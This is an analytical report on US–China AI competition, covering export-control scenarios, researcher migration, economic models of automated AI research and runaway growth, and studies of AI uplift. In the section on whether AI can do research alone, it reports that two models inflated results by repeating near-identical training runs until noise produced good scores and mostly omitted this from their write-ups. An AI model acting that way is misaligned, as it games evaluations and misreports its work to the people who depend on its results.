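Forecasts for China are more pessimistic than its results so far, but they are not evidence of what the controls have done. Ahmed says China could lag by up to nine months, and Lin saw at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years.

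In December 2026 Rhodium Group modelled two policies. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies. In the strict scenario, it enforces the rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the compute installed in the United States as a multiple of all the compute available to Chinese firms:

| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
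|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group calculates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap from 6-fold to 12-fold. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the earlier conversion gives a lag 2.6 months longer, up from 6.8 months to 9.4. The result is close to Ahmed's upper figure, though this doesn't prove that either is right.

By 2030, China's own chip factories matter as much as American policy. The United States has five times as much compute as China whether China has access to American chips but makes few of its own, or makes many but has lost that access. If the American stock is the same in every scenario, access to American chips and success in making its own each add compute equal to 13% to 14% of that stock to China's total. The difference between a 5-to-1 and a 17-to-1 gap corresponds to a lag of five to eight months,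 depending on how fast the frontier moves.

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios may be the most likely outcome, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House keep Washington from committing to either. If officials enforce the rule in some months and not in others, researchers will find it very hard to work out how much compute China lost.

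### Did scarcity help Chinese developers?

The gap in benchmark scores shrank for years while the controls were in force, and in February 2025 R1 briefly matched the best American model in user ratings, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. Measured in months, the lag stayed about the same. Critics of the controls can argue that it should have grown if chips were decisive.

One explanation is that Chinese developers had to become more efficient. DeepSeek's communication software for its H800s is a convincing example, since engineers with ordinary H100s would have had less reason to write it. Mixtures of experts and memory-saving techniques are less convincing examples, because Google researchers published work on large mixtures of experts in 2017, long before any shortage in China, and every company that serves millions of users wants to save memory.

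Efficiency that comes from scarcity also does little to close the gap if everyone can copy it. When DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the cost of training, an American company with ten times the chips can use it too and keep its ten-to-one advantage. China gains relative to the United States only if American developers ignore the method or can't use it, or if it works better with few chips than with many.

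Another argument is that the controls built up China's chip industry. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others believe tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance. Companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips will plausibly order more from Huawei and help it fix its software. But China had already set up a national chipmaking fund in 2014, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy, while restrictions on memory and foreign factories held it back. Huawei's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's, so any gain for China from a stronger chip industry is mostly still to come.

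A more basic problem with the critics' best evidence, the steady lag, is that we don't know what would have happened without the controls. Between 2022 and 2025, China gained ground in researchers, and its companies learned a great deal from published work and American models. With free access to chips as well, they might have caught up. We would expect a steady lag if the controls did nothing, but also if they kept China from closing the gap by several months.

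### Fewer researchers moving to the United States

Stanford's *Inside the AI Index* reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year.

Stanford HAI's full *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) suggests a less drastic change. Its section on mobility measures net flow, the number of people who move into a country minus the number who leave. For the United States, this fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The 89% drop is therefore probably in net flow, not arrivals. For example, if 300 researchers arrive each month and 64 leave, the net flow is 236. If departures then rise to 274 while arrivals stay the same, net flow falls by 89%, to 26.

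The figures are 12-month averages, and their decimals are consistent with whole numbers of people divided by 12, so they seem to be monthly. That would mean a net gain of about 3,900 people a year at the peak and 312 in 2025. The United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors by the same count, so it is still gaining, but only slightly relative to its total. The data come from the company Zeki, which identifies talent only outside China, so they are a poor guide to the movement that matters most for comparing the United States with China.

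The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* gives the United States a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. The American figure is roughly the difference between the number of authors in the sample who work in the United States (34% of just over 10,000) and the number who earned their first degrees there (13%). It therefore reflects moves over whole careers, many of them made long before the recent changes in policy. Neither country's figure is a count of arrivals and departures during 2025.

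The same study shows more clearly that Chinese researchers increasingly stay in China. The share of authors with a first degree from China who work there rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. There were 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated one in China, down from 46. The Carnegie researchers suggest that China's AI boom has made jobs easier to find and that American visa restrictions have made it harder to leave.

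Visas can explain only part of China's gain, because the share of all authors who took their first degree in China also rose, from 46% to 57%. People who both studied and worked in China went from about 26% of authors to 39%. That figure would have reached 32% if only the share of China-educated authors who stayed had changed, or if only the share educated in China had changed, so each accounts for about half of the increase.

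### Visa costs and returning researchers

The newest American measures came too late to affect those figures much. In September 2025 President Trump raised the fee for sponsoring an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, to $100,000. Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026) reports that two federal judges have since blocked the fee. In August 2026 the government proposed a new one of $103,265. The Department of Homeland Security's proposal *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would charge foreign students $70,000 for a first period of work during or after their studies and $30,000 for any later one.

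A hundred thousand dollars is about the price of three H100s, and OpenAI was granting its employees far more than that in shares. Such a fee would hardly stop a leading AI company from hiring someone it badly wanted. It would matter more to start-ups and to new graduates not yet recognised as exceptional, so it could reduce the number of future researchers without affecting today's frontier teams.

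There are signs of this at the start of research careers. Huxiu's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026) reports that international applications to American doctoral programmes for 2026–27 fell by 21% and student visas by 23%. These figures cover all subjects. A popular AI programme that rejects most applicants could lose a fifth of them and still fill every place, so enrolment figures wouldn't show any decline in the quality of its students.

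China has meanwhile made itself more attractive to researchers. It now offers young scientists a visa that doesn't require an invitation from a Chinese employer, and Huxiu says that researchers in a Chinese talent programme returned because they could have their own laboratory, team and funding sooner. Senior people who have moved include Wu Yonghui, who left Google in 2025 to lead research at ByteDance's Seed team, and Yao Shunyu, who went from OpenAI to Tencent. It is still unclear whether China can attract many top researchers who are not of Chinese origin.

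### Why losing researchers takes longer to show

These changes have not yet visibly affected the best models. American companies still lead by about as much as before, although China's share of top researchers has grown quickly. This could mean researchers matter less than chips, but the effects of losing researchers would take much longer to appear even if researchers mattered more.

A country that stops receiving chips falls behind quickly because other countries' stocks grow so fast. If its compute would otherwise have doubled every year, then after one year without new chips it has half the compute it would have had, and after five years it has 3%. The stock of researchers changes far more slowly. In 2025, net inflow of researchers to the United States was about 3,600 below its peak. If that shortfall continued every year, the country would have about 2% fewer researchers after one year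 than if inflow had stayed at its peak, and 8% fewer after five.

Training adds another delay. An American doctorate often takes five or six years, so if fewer students apply in 2026, the drop in graduates would reach companies only in the early 2030s. By then, AI may have changed what researchers do. When a senior researcher leaves, the national headcount barely changes, but the effect is faster because that person takes knowledge of methods along and may take colleagues too.

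German and Austrian universities lost scientists to Nazi dismissals and buildings to Allied bombing. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how these losses affected departments' output. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its facilities. The damage from losing scientists lasted for decades, while departments recovered from the bombing.

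The result suggests that the first few years are too soon to judge the effects of losing researchers. It is weaker evidence that people matter more than chips, because a mathematician who had lost an office could work somewhere else, while a team without chips can't train a large model. Germany could also rebuild its laboratories after the war, whereas China can recover from a chip shortage only if its own factories catch up or American policy changes.

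## Whether automated AI research would make compute decisive

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of human AI researchers, would let a country use chips to add research labour, which until recently it had to acquire separately. The argument that compute would then decide which country leads assumes that AI systems can do this work. If so, a country with more compute could run more automated researchers as well as more experiments. Once automated researchers far outnumbered human ones, the size of the human workforce would no longer affect which country leads.

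The argument fails if AI can do only part of the work, or if people remain cheaper than the chips that would replace them. It is also weaker if a country can get automated researchers without owning many chips.

### The two countries with automated researchers

In the earlier example, country A has 10 units of compute and 1 unit of researchers, and country B has 1 unit of compute and 2 units of researchers. With σ and γ both at 0.5, A does 1.36 times as much research as B. Now suppose that each unit of compute can run *n* units of automated researchers, all as good as human ones, and that each country divides its compute between automated researchers and experiments in whatever way produces the most research.

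If A uses *x* units of compute to run automated researchers, it has 10 − *x* units left for experiments and 1 + *nx* units of labour. At σ = 0.5, output is highest when a country has √*n* times as many units of labour as of compute for experiments. With *n* = 5, A uses about 3 of its 10 units for automated researchers. This gives it almost 16 units of labour and leaves 7 units of compute for experiments, and its output rises from 1.82 to 9.74. B uses 3% of its compute for automated researchers, and its output rises by only 0.3% because it already had more researchers than its chips could support.

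| Automated researchers per unit of compute | A's output | B's output | A's output as a multiple of B's | A doubles human researchers | A doubles compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.36 | +83% | +5% |
| 1 | 5.50 | 1.33 | 4.13 | +9% | +91% |
| 5 | 9.74 | 1.34 | 7.29 | +2% | +98% |
| 50 | 15.38 | 1.60 | 9.63 | +0.2% | +100% |

A's lead grows because it can use its surplus compute to run automated researchers, which make up for its shortage of human ones. B has no surplus compute, and it benefits from running automated researchers only if a unit of compute can run more than four of them. Automation also reverses the best policy for A. Before automation, adding human researchers helped A far more than adding chips, but now A gains almost nothing from it.

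When both countries run some automated researchers, A's output is (10*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) times B's. This ratio approaches 10, the ratio of their compute, as *n* grows. The formula doesn't contain σ, because each country is in effect spending a single budget once compute can buy either input. At *n* = 5, A's output is 7.3 times B's whether σ is 0.5, 1 or 2, whereas without automation the ratio ranged from 1.36 to 2.97. Uncertainty about σ therefore matters much less for the size of A's lead when both countries automate.

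The value of *n* also shows how much an automated researcher costs relative to a human one. Embrey recommends choosing units so that a typical company spends as much on a unit of compute as on a unit of researchers. In those units, *n* = 1 means that an automated researcher costs the same as a human one, and even then A's lead triples. At *n* = 5, the automated researcher costs a fifth as much. Tadepalli cites an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the compute needed to run a model with a given score on a science test by a factor of 3.2 a year. At that rate, *n* would rise from 5 to about 50 in two years.

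The effect on the frontier lag could be large. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in the earlier calibration, a 1.36-fold lead in research puts B's methods 3.4 months behind in the long run, and a 7.3-fold lead puts them about 22 months behind.

### When progress would run away

The example leaves out a feedback loop. Automated researchers improve algorithms, and better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers. In the model of Whitfill and Wu, research labour is *H* + *SK*<sub>inf</sub>/*c*. Here *H* is the number of human researchers, *K*<sub>inf</sub> is the compute that runs automated ones, and *c*/*S* is the compute that each of these needs, which falls as algorithmic efficiency *S* rises. They held the number of chips fixed and worked out when *S* would grow explosively. In the notation used earlier, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how quickly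 ideas get harder to find:

| σ | Condition for runaway growth |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 |
| 1 | λ(1 − γ) > β |
| Above 1 | λ > β |

When σ is below 1, fixed experiment compute caps research output, so growth can become explosive only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause explosive growth. At σ = 1, output has no cap, but doubling labour less than doubles it. Above 1, output eventually grows in proportion to labour, so growth can become explosive if better algorithms add research faster than ideas get harder to find.

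In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues put λ/β at about 1. If that is right, growth is on the threshold when σ is above 1. When σ is 1 and γ is two-thirds, λ/β would have to be more than 3 for growth to cross the threshold.

Forethought's Tom Davidson objects that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the number of useful experiments grows in proportion to *S*, both inputs grow together, and the condition becomes λ > β whatever the value of σ. This argument fails if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the largest models. Davidson tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

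Runaway growth would turn a small lead in efficiency into a large one. Suppose that two countries have the same chips and researchers, but one has algorithms that are 10% more efficient. Suppose too that the growth rate of efficiency rises with the square root of efficiency, and that the follower would reach infinite efficiency in 24 months, which in reality means running into some limit that the model omits. The leader would get there in just under 23 months. It would be 22% more efficient than the follower after 12 months, over 90% more efficient after 20 and about five times as efficient after 22. The frontier lag would stay at about five weeks throughout, but five weeks of progress adds far more efficiency at the end than at the beginning.

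In this example, better human researchers could have produced the 10% head start. So if growth does run away, a country's researchers may matter a great deal shortly beforehand, even though they no longer matter afterward.

Without runaway growth, A's lead eventually stops growing. If both countries have plenty of automated labour and σ is below 1, A's research output is about ten times B's, matching the ratio of their compute. If λ/β is 1, A's algorithms end up ten times as efficient as B's and remain so. Compute determines which country leads with or without runaway growth, but a small lead becomes enormous only with it.

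### Two models from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without additional chips or people. This depends on the product of three numbers: how much extra research improves efficiency, how much extra efficiency improves capability, and how much extra capability adds to research. Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1.

If research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, then 1% more research effort raises efficiency by about 1%. Gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, takes about 15% more efficiency. A model that scores one point higher must therefore make research at least 15% more productive, or the next point will take longer than the last.

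Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI falls short of that. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that had no clear effect on productivity. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, but also that the gain per point is rising. The gain from each of the last few points could therefore be much higher than 9%.

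An acceleration could also be brief. If two processes each use half of the compute needed for training, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, efficiency only doubles. Further progress then depends on the process that AI can't improve.

One extreme case in their appendix is especially important for comparing countries. It assumes that better algorithms help only as far as a country has the training compute to exploit them, as some of the evidence on scale suggests. Under that assumption, effective compute in their formula can't exceed the square of training compute. A country with ten times its rival's training compute therefore has a ceiling 100 times as high, and the rival can't raise its own ceiling by running more automated researchers.

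Tadepalli's model is more useful for working out when headcount stops mattering. He separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore needs each of them to more than double whenever cumulative research doubles. (For capability, the thing that has to double is the most research that people could do with unlimited AI help.)

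He estimates 3.45 doublings for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The capability figure relies on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. His data on efficiency are poor, and the model leaves out experiment compute, a shortage of which might stop an explosion even when both conditions hold.

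As long as people have to do some tasks, research output in his model can't exceed *L*/(1 − α)<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>. Here *L* is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity between tasks. This ceiling is proportional to headcount. We can add his tasks to the two-country example, with *n* = 5 and both elasticities at 0.5:

| Share of research tasks that AI can do | A's output as a multiple of B's | A doubles human researchers |
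|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | +83% |
| 20% | 2.0 | +73% |
| 50% | 3.7 | +46% |
| 80% | 6.7 | +10% |
| All | 7.3 | +2% |

Partial automation already gives A most of its extra lead. But even when AI can do half of the tasks, A would gain 46% from doubling its human researchers. The number of human researchers stops mattering only when automation is nearly complete.

### Forecasts for the United States and China

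AI Futures Project expects compute to decide the contest. It estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, and expected these shares to last through 2027. In its scenario, China puts 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. The American lead is modest because the rest of the country's chips belong to other companies.

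AI Futures Project argues that Chinese talent could not make up the difference. In its model, a 1,000-fold increase in the number of researchers, all of them as good as the best people in the field, made progress only 25 times as fast. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would have very little effect.

This comparison makes human researchers look less valuable than they are, because the first few doublings of a workforce usually help most. If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of talent, and 1,000 times the talent produces a 25-fold gain, then four times the talent would speed up progress by about 90%. But some of the 25-fold gain comes from quality. If quality accounts for a factor of six, the median guess in the survey that Forethought reported, four times as many ordinary researchers would speed up progress by a third, which is still substantial.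 The argument works better for a world with automated research, where a fourfold lead in people would be tiny compared with the number of automated researchers in either country.

If more compute produces more AI research, either the United States or China could benefit, depending on when an intelligence explosion occurs. AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if the United States enforces its controls poorly, or by the late 2030s if it enforces them well. It concedes that China would be in a strong position if an intelligence explosion came only in the 2030s.

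Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible outcomes. In one, the United States tightens chip controls and stops distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic reasons that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that this cycle will speed up as AI systems do more of the research. A lead in compute would then produce a lead in algorithms.

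A lead that long requires some such compounding. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute under stricter controls. By the earlier conversion, an 11-fold ratio in training compute gives a lag of 9 months if effective compute at the frontier grows 24-fold a year, or 16 months if it grows sixfold. If automated research doubled the pace of progress in both countries, these lags would halve, because the follower would cover the same distance in less time. The longer lead that Anthropic describes requires China to miss much of the acceleration. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has long supported chip controls.

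According to Rhodium Group, the wider dispute is over whether full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect a decisive advantage and think the United States has only a short time to use its lead in compute. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls regard self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI.

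People who expect gradual change could still accept that compute will decide who leads. Gradual change would give a follower more time to build or buy chips, which is why the two sides disagree about controls. Rhodium Group treats self-improvement as a spectrum and thinks full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be near.

Forecasts of when research will be automated vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. A 2025 survey asked a milder question, whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naively extrapolating recent acceleration leads to superintelligence,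 AI far more capable than people, within a year. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one of its own thresholds for automated research by late 2027.

### How much AI speeds up human researchers

The best evidence of an acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra notes that Anthropic's policy defines a "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already met that definition.

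Anthropic's redactions make these findings hard to check, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Automated researchers might also be less useful to a company under export controls, which can't buy more chips whenever it needs them, as Anthropic can.

Estimates of how much AI helps each researcher are less direct. By one count, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and their other work (not the one between researchers and chips) is 1, eight times the code makes the researcher √8, or 2.83, times as productive. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* shows that this figure changes by no more than 3% for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. Spread over the 16 index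 points in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a 2.83-fold gain is less than 7% a point, under half of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs.

This is the reasoning of one METR researcher, Kwa, and others there disagree with it. One weakness is that it assumes the extra code is worth writing. A team that can test many more product ideas will merge much more code even if it finds good ideas no more often than before.

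Surveys are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a survey Anthropic had used to assess the risk from automated research. It found that the results provided little information because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that last problem with a randomized pilot. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. That gain would meet the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues if it applied to all research and Fable 5 scored less than about four points above Opus 4.6. But speeding up a script is the kind of task that AI does best, because anyone can measure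 the result at once.

All of these studies measure people working with AI. They show that compute already adds to research labour, but the gain still depends on having researchers. If AI doubles every researcher's output, a country with twice as many researchers as another still has twice as much research labour. The number of researchers starts to matter less only when AI can do research without them.

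### Can AI do research alone?

Epoch AI tested this by asking AI systems to match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Sol's method, adjusted for its slower training, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

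Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their write-ups mostly left this out. A person would therefore have to check everything they produced, which reduces the labour saved.

Newer models did better, but the human method was probably in their training data. It evidently was for GPT-6 Astra, which got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result. Carrying out a complicated idea is evidently still hard for these systems, even when they don't have to come up with it.

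The test is limited to a single invention, and 3,000 chip-hours would cost only about $6,000 at $2 an hour. The human comparison also comes from a paper that was worth publishing, so it does not represent a researcher's normal week of work. Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast and plan to repeat the test.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, but the authors knew the questions better than any ordinary reviewer would.

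The difference between engineering and research appears in other tests. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), METR's time horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Success on those tasks was mostly easy to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

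Newer models have not closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November 2026 on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of how much AI contributes to its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI is doing work that would otherwise have required more employees, leaving the pace of progress unchanged. The statements may also cover different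 periods or have been made for different reasons.

So the premise that AI can do researchers' work is true of much of the engineering but not yet of research as a whole. Current systems are somewhere in the middle rows of the last table, but nobody has a good enough list of research tasks to say where. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only the totals.

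### What could weaken the advantage

Human judgement might stay scarce after AI has taken over everything else. Someone has to decide which questions are worth the compute, and a bad choice wastes more when thousands of automated researchers act on it. Some evidence suggests AI is improving at this too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. But choosing between existing options is easier than coming up with a new research direction.

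Even if humans still have to supply the judgement, a few hundred excellent researchers might be enough to direct an enormous automated workforce, and both the United States and China have that many. The quality of a country's best researchers would then matter more than it does now, and its total number of researchers would matter less.

Experiments might also remain the bottleneck, as the results for σ below 1 suggest. This is a good reason to doubt runaway growth, but compute would still be important because experiments run on chips. With unlimited automated labour at σ = 0.5, A's research output can't exceed 20 and B's can't exceed 2, so A still has a tenfold lead.

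That lead disappears if only near-frontier experiments are useful and A also trains models ten times as large. A would then have larger models, but its methods would not improve any faster.

Leaks are a more serious problem for the argument. AI Futures Project says that companies constantly learn one another's methods from papers, products and former employees. If every improvement in algorithms reaches the follower within months, the follower also benefits from the leader's automated researchers. Tighter security could slow the leaks, but AI Futures Project warns that researchers forced to work in isolation might quit.

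A rival could also steal the finished model, which would improve its standing far more than its research output. Suppose that A's automated researchers are good enough for *n* = 50 and B's only for *n* = 5, so that A's research output is 11.5 times B's. If B steals A's model, the ratio falls only to 9.6, because B still has few chips to run it on. But B would immediately have the same best model as A, so its frontier lag would drop to zero until A built a better one.

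Developers in B could also use A's model over the internet. Anthropic says Chinese companies use American models to speed up their own research, and its scenario of a close race assumes they will continue. A company that does this is in effect borrowing the chips that run the model. In the example, even unlimited foreign labour would raise B's output by at most 50% at σ = 0.5, because B would still have to run its experiments on its own chips. The gain would be much larger if labour could replace experiments.

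The maker of the best automated researcher might therefore keep it for itself. How much that would add to A's lead depends on σ. If only A has automated researchers, with *n* = 50, its lead is 11.5 at σ = 0.5 and 25 at σ = 1, instead of 9.6 in both cases. When compute and labour are complements, B loses little by lacking automated researchers, because it is already short of chips.

Keeping the system secret would also keep it from other companies in the same country. Suppose A has five equal companies and only one has the automated researchers, while B pools everything in one project with equally good automated researchers. A's leading company then does only 1.9 times as much research as B, although A as a whole has ten times the compute. The AI Futures Project forecasts nearly the same ratio for 2027, with the leading American company holding 15% to 20% of the world's compute and China's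 national project holding 10%.
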